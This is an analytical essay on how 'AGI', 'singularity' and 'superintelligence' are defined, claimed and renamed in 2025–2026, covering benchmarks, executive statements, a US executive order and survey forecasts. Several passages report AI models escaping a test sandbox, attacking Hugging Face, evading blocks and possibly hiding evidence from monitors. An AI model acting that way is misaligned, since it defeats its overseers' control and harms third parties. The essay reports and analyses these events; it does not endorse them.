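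ARC Prize compares companies by their Standard scores because every model gets the same interface, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation and not on general intelligence. That goes too far for this benchmark, because even without OpenAI's own features, Astra scored about twice as much as Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30%.

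ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measured efficiency by counting actions and used about 500 members of the public as a baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

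ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had announced when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof, so it was not moving the threshold after seeing the result. Its reason was that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The definition also covers "any skill", which no finite set of games can establish. A benchmark like this can therefore show that a system falls short of AGI, but not that it has reached it. The count of actions also starts only when the game does, so it leaves out the enormous amount of text that Astra learned from beforehand, which is what Bach objects to.

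### Fixing the term or dropping it

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to define AGI with a score that doesn't depend on wages or contracts. They took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of data on how people's test results cluster. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics. Like GPT-4, it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

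An assistant with that zero cannot store what it learned on Monday and has to be told again on Tuesday, however good its mathematics. As with the two harnesses, there is also the question of whether software that keeps a model's earlier work should count as the model's own memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such substitutes, and think a very large store of recent text hides the missing ability.

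The best objection is that the theory rests on correlations found in people, and a program's abilities need not cluster in the same way. A psychologist can judge a person's reasoning from a few puzzles because people who solve those puzzles tend to solve others like them. Training might make a program excellent at the kinds of puzzle in the test but leave it poor at similar ones that the test left out. A score of 100% would therefore be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Testers could reduce the problem by writing new tasks for each ability, but they would lose some of the simplicity that makes a single score attractive.

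Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. Its vagueness also lets them put off deciding what a system is for and how to tell whether it works, a habit the paper calls "generality debt". The Microsoft agreement is a good example, because the partners built a relationship worth billions on the term in 2019 and were still negotiating six years later over who could say what it meant. The paper recommends replacing AGI with more specific and varied goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

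Specific goals can leave out what the early AGI researchers cared about, the ability to handle a task that nobody had listed. The field had plenty of specific goals in the 1990s, but general ability was not among them, so Goertzel and others wanted a shared name for work on it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that generality can itself be made a specific goal, and ARC-AGI-3 partly does this by testing how quickly a system learns a new game. Dropping the word would still be a practical problem for OpenAI, which has raised money and made promises in terms of AGI. If it did so without saying what replaced the word in its Charter, nobody could tell when its promise to help a rival applied.

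OpenAI has since proposed a specific measure for another purpose. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it suggests basing safety thresholds partly on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

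(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

so a model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure is better. It would be harder to argue about this number than about AGI, provided everyone used the same text and divided it into words in the same way. But no particular perplexity corresponds to outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

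## Claims in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened an essay on 10 June 2025 with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He made this larger claim fifteen months before OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived. In 2026, Altman and Elon Musk both said outright that the world was in the singularity. Neither gave a test for the word, so journalists supplied their own, conflicting definitions.

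### Altman's event horizon

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman never explains what he means by an event horizon. Vinge's interviewer had used the phrase for the idea that nobody can see beyond the singularity. Altman must mean something else, because his essay is full of forecasts. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity, and people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but he also wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit", which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's opaque wall.

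The forecast for 2026 came true. Shivam reports that in July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. The forecast was fairly safe, since "novel insights" is a broad term and Altman runs a company that was trying to build such systems. Still, he made a correct forecast when, by his account, we had already passed the horizon. The forecast for 2027 can hardly fail, because Altman wrote only that the robots "may" arrive.

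The phrase makes better sense as a claim that there is no way back. Altman thought the least likely part of the work, the scientific insights behind OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3, was already done. Nobody can unlearn those insights, and the money that AI earns pays for more data centres. But AI companies can stop, whereas no rocket, however powerful, can climb out of a black hole's horizon. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*. The next month more than 1,100 researchers asked governments to prepare ways of slowing it. But one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone. Altman's sentence is therefore more believable as a forecast that people won't turn back than as a statement that they can't.

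Altman's evidence that the takeoff had started was modest. Scientists had told OpenAI that AI made them two or three times more productive, and some of them were using it to do AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. Fortune (2025) also took him to mean that researchers were using AI to build better AI. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so this kind of loop is not new, though the machines' share of the work may be. The loop may also never develop into full self-improvement, even though the word "larval" suggests that it will.

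### The case for a gradual singularity

Altman also claimed that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is "one smooth curve". This follows from the arithmetic of doubling. If something doubles every year, it will be 32 times its present size in five years, and five years ago it was a thirty-second of its present size. This is true on every date, so people living through such growth would always feel that the great change was about to happen and that the recent past had been uneventful. They would also get used to each advance, as when someone amazed that a program can write a good paragraph soon wants to know when it will write a good novel.

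The best argument for this reading is a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which has no starting date. People at the time saw one mill or canal after another. Someone in Manchester in 1790 who said that a great transformation had begun would have been right, even without a decisive event to point to. If superhuman AI arrives in the same way, anyone who waits for an unmistakable break will recognise it decades late. The technology writer Mark Pesce, whom Vinge called a "Gradualist", now describes the present as "peri-singular", meaning a period of indefinite length between a time when the singularity was unthinkable and a time when people will be unable to think of anything else.

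Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual change with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version. But Kurzweil denied that there would be any rupture, and Altman's smooth curve is very like his. The article makes a better point when it argues that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new capability as a sign that it has arrived. To rule that out, Altman would have to say what the curve measures and how high it must go, and he says neither. If no point on the curve is special, none can be the event horizon that he says we have passed.

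Technology can progress smoothly and still change society abruptly. Water on a steady flame warms steadily until it reaches 100°C, then turns to steam. Kevin Kelly recently agreed with a reader that the "old fashioned" singularity was a phase transition like this, "like a black hole horizon", and that people, himself included, had confused it with an intelligence explosion. He thinks such a transition could come any day, long before an explosion. If he is right, smooth technological progress is no reason to expect the change to feel "manageable", as Altman predicts it will.

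### The declarations of 2026

A few days after Altman's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, claimed that his company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". The blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, notes that people usually took such claims to mean only that AI was getting better quickly. Musk said in January 2026 that the singularity had begun, and he repeated the claim in July. By then OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Altman made his own declaration on a podcast four days after the disclosure.

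| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Words | Apparent sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Musk | That we have entered the singularity (prinz's paraphrase) | Not explained |
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Near, but still ahead |
| 22 July | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Not explained; he was replying to a post about recent advances |
| 25 July | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." | A gradual and welcome change that is under way |
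| Late July | Musk | "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." | AI beats people in many fields |
| Reported in August | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | "made up" | Talk of a singularity, or of conscious AI, is speculation |

Reports made these positions look more alike than they were. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted Hassabis alongside Altman and Musk, and concluded that the people who build frontier AI increasingly believe its event horizon "is already behind us". But Hassabis's foothills metaphor places the singularity in the future, and he had described current progress with AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

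Shivam lists Huang among four leaders who declared the singularity, based on his remark in March that AGI had effectively been achieved. Huang later dismissed the whole discussion, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. His two statements are consistent if AGI doesn't automatically lead to a singularity, but anyone who treats the terms as equivalent will think he contradicted himself.

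Musk's late-July version at least offers a reason, but a weak one, because machines were superhuman at particular things well before anyone proposed that the singularity had begun. Amodei avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", which is also mathematically sounder because an exponential has no singularity.

### How the press defined the word

Most reports of Altman's remark defined the singularity. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) called it the moment AI becomes better than humans at generating results. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, after which rapid progress may be hard to control fully. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* defined it as AI surpassing human intelligence and beginning to improve itself faster than people can predict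 or control. The information-systems scholars Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter gave a similar definition in an article for *The Conversation*, which the University of Sydney republished as *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026).

The table sorts seven definitions by what each one requires. Shivam's article appeared in *Business Standard* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's in *Fortune*.

| Outlet | AI surpasses people | AI improves itself | People lose control | People can't predict |
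|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fortune* | Yes | | | |
| The Jerusalem Post | Yes | | | |
| ABC News | | Yes | Possibly | |
| *Business Standard* | | Yes | | Yes |
| Al Jazeera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| *The Conversation* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBTimes UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether Altman was right depends largely on how the singularity is defined. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have been reached, because AI models can now solve mathematical problems that people can't. He has a good case by that newspaper's definition. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Al Jazeera, "We aren't there yet." He was using the term to mean AI so capable, and advancing so fast, that it transforms civilisation in ways people cannot control or predict, so he and Romano might agree on all the facts.

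The longer definitions combine the core claims of the three schools that Yudkowsky separated in 2007. They are harder to satisfy, because a system could surpass people without improving itself, or improve itself while under firm control. Riemer and Peter write that the term has "a precise meaning" and attribute their definition to Vinge's 1993 essay. But the event Vinge described didn't require self-improvement or a machine, and one of his four routes to it was improving the human brain biologically.

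In July *Fortune* had defined the singularity as AI surpassing humans, but by November its definition had changed. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders think we have entered a turning point "when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up". Either condition can hold without the other. For example, cheap programs that write mediocre legal claims could produce more of them than the courts can process, even if no program were a better lawyer than a human.

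### What the critics answered

For Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, the main problem is that none of the executives has said what the word means. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several meanings and argues that none has come true. People have not merged with computers, as Kurzweil expects they will. There is no age of abundance, and some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. People can still switch the machines off. No one has built the ultraintelligent machine that Good described in 1965. For a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and he counts at most two that current systems can manage.

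The last of these points is the strongest, because Good's machine has to surpass everyone at everything. The evidence about hiring is weaker. As Axios observes, even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, so the job market might be one of the last places where it appears. The point about switching machines off also needs qualifying, because people have to know when to do it. O hEigeartaigh says that the attack on Hugging Face went on for several days before OpenAI's staff realised that the model had reached the open internet.

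That attack persuaded James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, to agree with Altman. He told Business Insider that AI had already "slipped from our control". Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker, which had set up a foothold outside OpenAI's systems and changed tactics whenever something blocked it. However, OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the test, and was able to shut them down once it knew about the attack. Barrat is right that people lost control of these models for some days, but that isn't enough for a singularity, since people also lose control of large computer worms.

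Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that it had done neither. The economist Ajay Agrawal similarly said that AI systems "do not want anything". Both are fair descriptions of the attack, in which the models were pursuing a test score, as people had told them to. But a machine does not need desires of its own to improve itself. A company could instruct a system to design a better one, and give its successor the same instruction.

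Riemer and Peter's main objection is that a language model stops learning when its training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards. To make it smarter, people would have to begin another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. But Good's argument doesn't depend on a model becoming more intelligent as it works. In his version each machine designs the next one, and a model with fixed settings could do that if it were a good enough researcher. Riemer and Peter's more important observation is that people still start every round of improvement.

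They also deny that AI could "surpass" people in general, arguing that human and machine abilities don't fall on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good reason not to rank present systems above or below people. It would not apply to a system that beat people at every task, because that system would be ahead however the abilities were weighted.

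Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own claim. He pointed out that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity requires AI to have taken over the work of improving AI, then by Altman's timetable it is more than a year and a half away. Altman could answer that he meant a gradual singularity, which starts when AI does a small fraction of that work. His two statements would then be consistent, but his announcement on the podcast would be much less dramatic than it sounded.

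### Crossing a horizon without noticing

Nick Bostrom's reply seems the most favourable to Altman. He told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know exactly when people have entered the singularity. The Week quotes a fuller version, in which he compares entering it to falling into a black hole. At some point the traveller will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be separated from the rest of the universe for ever, yet everything will still seem the same. This is sound physics for a large black hole. The comparison also appears to make Altman's claim impossible to refute, because if people notice nothing when they cross, the fact that life in 2026 seems ordinary is no evidence that they haven't crossed.

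But a traveller who feels nothing at the horizon can still calculate whether they have crossed it. They can work out the hole's mass from the orbits of nearby stars, use the mass to find the Schwarzschild radius, and compare that radius with their own position. This works because physicists have a theory of what makes a horizon and know which quantities to measure. Nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence explosions, but there are relevant things to measure. Bostrom mentioned one when he said that AI shows only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because it lacks continual learning. Working with it is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He evidently thinks that outside evidence can show how far the process has gone, whatever it feels like to live through.

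A deeper difficulty in the physics is that the position of an event horizon depends on the future. Imagine a hollow shell of light, with the mass of Sagittarius A*, closing in on a person at its centre. The person feels no pull from the shell and cannot see it coming. The event horizon forms at the centre while the shell is still at twice its Schwarzschild radius, about 42 seconds before it shrinks to that radius. Light that leaves the person after the horizon forms cannot escape. But if the shell somehow scattered before reaching its Schwarzschild radius, the light would escape and the person would never have been inside a horizon.

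A claim that history has passed a point of no return has the same structure. Suppose governments agreed in 2028 to halt work on self-improving AI, and the halt lasted. Altman's sentence of June 2025 would then have been false when he wrote it, although nothing about June 2025 would have changed. Under Bostrom's comparison, the claim can still be checked, but some of the evidence lies in the future. Whether machines are already improving their successors is easier to check, and some evidence on that exists now.

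### How much AI research AI does

Much of the evidence cited for a singularity concerns how fast AI is improving. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Shivam reports that this length rose from about four minutes for a Claude model of March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, or about seven and a half doublings in two years. This progress is remarkable, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was the work of machines. Roman Yampolskiy told Business Insider, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He disagrees with Barrat on this even though he thinks superintelligence would be both unpredictable and unsafe.

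New models have also been appearing faster. Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic released its next two frontier models after gaps of 186 and 73 days. Each gap was about 40% of the one before. Had that ratio continued, releases would have reached a finite-time singularity, with every later model appearing within the next seven weeks. Instead, the gaps averaged about 60 days across 2026. Frequent releases are also weak evidence that the singularity has begun, because companies decide what counts as a new version partly for marketing reasons.

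Anthropic's internal figures, which Shivam also reports, are more relevant. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products. In one test, Mythos Preview sped up training code by an average factor of about 52, compared with about four for a skilled human. In another experiment, on an open-ended AI safety problem, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap they had been asked to close, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. If these results are typical, machines already do some parts of AI research better than people do.

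They may not be typical, because a computer or a written rubric could score the answer in both tests. People chose the safety problem and wrote the rubric. Anthropic said that large gaps remain in the model's judgement about which goals to pursue, and recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". The company also has an interest in its models appearing capable, though that makes its caution about self-improvement more credible.

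A large gain in one part of research can leave the whole only a little faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose that half of a research project consists of coding, and that AI makes the coding fifty times faster. The project then goes 1.96 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Altman wrote that progress would be "quite different" if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. A decade in a year is a tenfold gain, so AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work. For a decade in a month, it would have to speed up more than 99%.

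In August 2026 much of the work still depended on people. Axios noted that they selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the enormous computing systems needed for training. Several companies were trying to change this. OpenAI had recruited Lilian Weng to lead work on recursive self-improvement, and investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence. These investments show that serious people expect AI to improve itself without human help, but think this still needs work.

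Three months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving." According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he warned that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control of the result. He described this self-improvement as something the next models might do, although he was trying to convey urgency and had every reason to say it had already begun if he thought so.

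## "Superintelligence" as a name for companies and government policy

Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division where Wang works, got its name in 2025, more than a year before he wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Companies first used the word for something they hoped to build, but by late 2026 some executives were using it for AI in general. By then the US government had also made "super intelligence" its official name for every kind of AI, including spam filters.

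### Company names

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They announced that a safe superintelligence would be their only goal and product. Their use of the word fits Bostrom's older definition, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, since they had nothing to sell yet and didn't claim to have built one.

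Zuckerberg used the word more loosely. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, meaning AI that knows its user well and helps them pursue their own goals. That describes the AI's purpose but not how capable it must be. He may have assumed it would also be smarter than any human, but a product could do everything he described without being that smart, as a good personal assistant does now.

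Microsoft followed in November 2025 with "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, used the term for very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A program that only diagnosed disease, but did so better than every doctor, would belong in the narrow column of Morris and colleagues' grid, beside AlphaFold. Suleyman's motive was sensible, because people can probably control a specialised system more easily than a general one, but he used the name "superintelligence" for something he was offering as an alternative to it.

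Zuckerberg and Musk replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls in 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. This could easily mislead investors. If an executive said that superintelligence had raised advertising revenue, the claim might be true of a program that ranks adverts, but an investor might think the company had built something far more valuable.

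### A ban that needs the older meaning

In October 2025 more than 800 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Investor.bg's *„Кръстниците на AI“ и стотици известни личности* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a media ally of President Trump, among them. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

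The demand for a ban makes sense only if "superintelligence" refers to something nobody has built. If Meta's existing products count as superintelligence, the ban comes too late, and an opponent can point out that people have used superintelligence for months without disaster, without answering any of the signatories' reasons.

The Statement's definition would still be hard to turn into law, because it describes a finished system while the prohibition applies to development. An inspector could not tell whether a half-trained model would eventually outperform everyone. The law would have to limit something measurable during development, such as the computing power used in training, and any such limit would probably stop some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as broad agreement among scientists and strong public support.

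### The renaming of September 2026

On 19 September, Trump began polling social-media users on alternatives to the name "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*, he soon dropped "Supreme Intelligence", blaming the Supreme Court for its poor showing, and offered a choice between "Superior" and "Extreme". On 22 September he instead told the UN General Assembly that US documents would use "the much more accurate term 'super' as opposed to artificial".

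He objected mainly to the word "artificial", which he thought made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He seems to have treated "super" simply as praise, but "superintelligence" already had a meaning. When an X user asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, how the two terms differed, Grok described superintelligence as a hypothetical intellect and cited Bostrom.

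A week after the speech, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Section 1 justifies the change by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but Section 3 defines super intelligence as everything that an existing federal law calls artificial intelligence. That law, reproduced on CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The new name therefore applies to thousands of ordinary systems as well as the few advanced ones used to justify it.

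The table applies three meanings of the word to the same cases.

| Case | Bostrom, 1998 | Statement, 2025 | Executive order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that learns from past email | No | No | Yes |
| A program that diagnoses better than any doctor and does nothing else | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Yes |
| An AI far better than all humans at essentially every cognitive task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
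| A genetically enhanced person who is equally capable | Yes | No | No |

The White House used the new term in describing America.gov, a government website that Trump launched on the day he signed the order, though nobody claims that it surpasses the best human minds. The site uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about federal services, and MeriTalk reports plans for it to handle passport renewals later.

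The order has had little direct legal effect so far. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not which technologies federal law covers. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts still use the term "AI". The article warns that federal terms could drift away from those in state laws and industry standards. A company might sell the same program under a federal policy that uses "SI" and a state law that uses "AI". Its lawyers can handle the difference in a sentence as long as the definitions match.

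They may not match for long. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities described in section 1. A broad definition would make the name unrelated to how capable a system is. A narrow one, limited to frontier systems, would exclude spam filters, which would then need a third name because the order also tells agencies not to call them AI. Trump can change the definition his agencies use, but only Congress can change it in statutes.

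### One sentence from the accord, read twice

Also on 29 September, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed what the White House calls its "Accord on Super Intelligence". The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The long extracts printed there and in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) refer to "frontier models" and don't mention super intelligence.

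In the accord, each company promises to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise shows how much the choice of meaning matters.

Suppose first that the models are superintelligences in Bostrom's sense. They would be far better at computer security than anyone the company employs, so its staff would have to block routes into other systems that they had not thought of. Monitoring might not help, because a model that could break in could probably also hide the evidence, and an outside auditor would face the same problem. The company could disconnect the models from everything, but then it would have little to sell. No company currently knows how to keep this promise, so none could honestly make it.

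If "superintelligence" has the order's meaning, the promise covers existing frontier models, such as those that broke into Hugging Face in July. Engineers can restrict a model's network access, search its logs and stage test attacks, and an auditor can check whether they did. Keeping the promise would be demanding but familiar security work, and a company that broke it would probably leave evidence.

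The seriousness of the accord's omissions also depends on which of the two readings applies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies could fix this for existing models by agreeing on a standard, but nobody yet knows what a standard for a superintelligence should contain.

The most misleading reading combines the two meanings. Someone who takes the title in Bostrom's sense and sees that the controls are ordinary may conclude that companies already know how to stop a superintelligence from hacking. The accord's name might also affect what the companies are held legally responsible for. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break public promises. The commission judges whether a claim is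 deceptive partly by how a reasonable consumer would understand it.

### The word in diplomacy

The new vocabulary quickly spread to other federal projects. On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force of his first term. By 4 October, when he named Jay Clayton to lead it, it had become the "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*.

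China still uses the term "AI". On 25 September the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and said that both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The different names could cause problems if the governments disagree about what the dialogue covers. One of its projects is an emergency system for warning each other of serious incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the system was not yet working in mid-November. If Washington narrowed its definition of SI to frontier models and a drone running cheap software fired on the wrong ship, the incident might fall under Beijing's definition of AI but outside Washington's definition of SI. An agreed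 list of the incidents the system covers would prevent this.

Translation can also hide the disagreement. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) quotes Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, as saying on 16 November that "artificial intelligence is a shared asset of humanity". VOA, which the US government funds, reported her as saying that SI should benefit all humanity. Anyone who read only VOA's version would think that Beijing had adopted Washington's term.

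Mao was responding to the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners had signed the day before to protect the supply chains behind AI. The text, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses "super intelligence" throughout and explains it only in a footnote: "For some participants, 'super intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'" Tseng takes this to mean that some signatories prefer the usual name, and the wording probably let them sign without adopting Trump's. That is more plausible than the literal reading, in which the other participants mean something else by the term, because the footnote gives no other meaning and the US order equates the two terms. The ambiguity matters little here, because the declaration protects things such as ports, energy networks and sensitive components, which the signatories can identify under either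 name.

### Whether the name misleads lawmakers

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, published the day before Trump signed the order, Sinha (2026) argues that the words people use for computer systems "misdirect public concern, and derail legal and policy frameworks". Sinha doesn't want to return to the old name, "artificial intelligence", because he thinks it was itself branding. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop, and McCarthy chose it largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics.

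Sinha's best example is "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a language model. The model, he writes, predicts likely text in the same way whether the result is true or false, but the word suggests that it normally perceives the truth and has briefly stopped. A lawmaker who accepts the metaphor may treat invented court cases as rare lapses instead of a risk in every answer.

Sinha makes a similar complaint about reports of "rogue" agents in the attack on Hugging Face. A legislator who imagines an escaped mind might write rules about minds and overlook that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test and that the agents used leaked passwords. Plain descriptions can mislead too. Sinha calls a language model a "text-prediction engine", and a regulator who relied on that phrase would hardly have expected a model to break into another company.

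The best reply to him is that a new name can convey what is at stake when the old one has become too familiar. In the fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes, the White House argues that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology. Even inaccurate names have sometimes helped people understand the stakes. The ozone layer never had a literal hole, but the phrase "ozone hole" probably helped the public grasp the danger, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible.

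But "ozone hole" also named a specific problem, which scientists could measure and watch for signs of recovery. Trump's term is too broad to help legislators in this way, because it covers spam filters as well as the model that attacked Hugging Face. A legal definition limited to the most capable systems would remove much of this difficulty.

Trump also wanted to convey mainly the benefits. He told the UN that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and dismissed warnings about it as a hoax. Hindustan Times describes the renaming as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter controls. If so, the word was an odd choice, because more than 800 people had already signed a demand to prohibit superintelligence.

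## How forecasts change with the definition

The wording of a question can move the expected date of advanced AI by decades. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every human task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about every human occupation gave the same chance only by 2116.

### Two questions in one survey

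For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) invited people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before the survey. About 15% replied (2,778 people), and each received a random selection of the questions. One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

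The first question drew 1,714 usable answers and the second 774. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI. The 69-year gap therefore comes from the difference between the questions. The forecasts also put full automation later than HLMI, which is strange. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

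The 2047 forecast is the year in which the average of respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, though journalists often loosely call it the median answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers before averaging the curves. A confident minority can move such an average a long way. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2050 and two others each give 20%, the average is 43%, although most of the group think it unlikely. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

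The gap is much smaller at 10% probability, which the averaged curves reach in 2027 for all tasks and in 2037 for all occupations. A government that wanted to prepare for a one-in-ten chance would get fairly similar advice from both groups.

### Why the gap is so large

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could explain the whole gap only if the group asked the other question thought a disaster that set research back by decades was quite likely.

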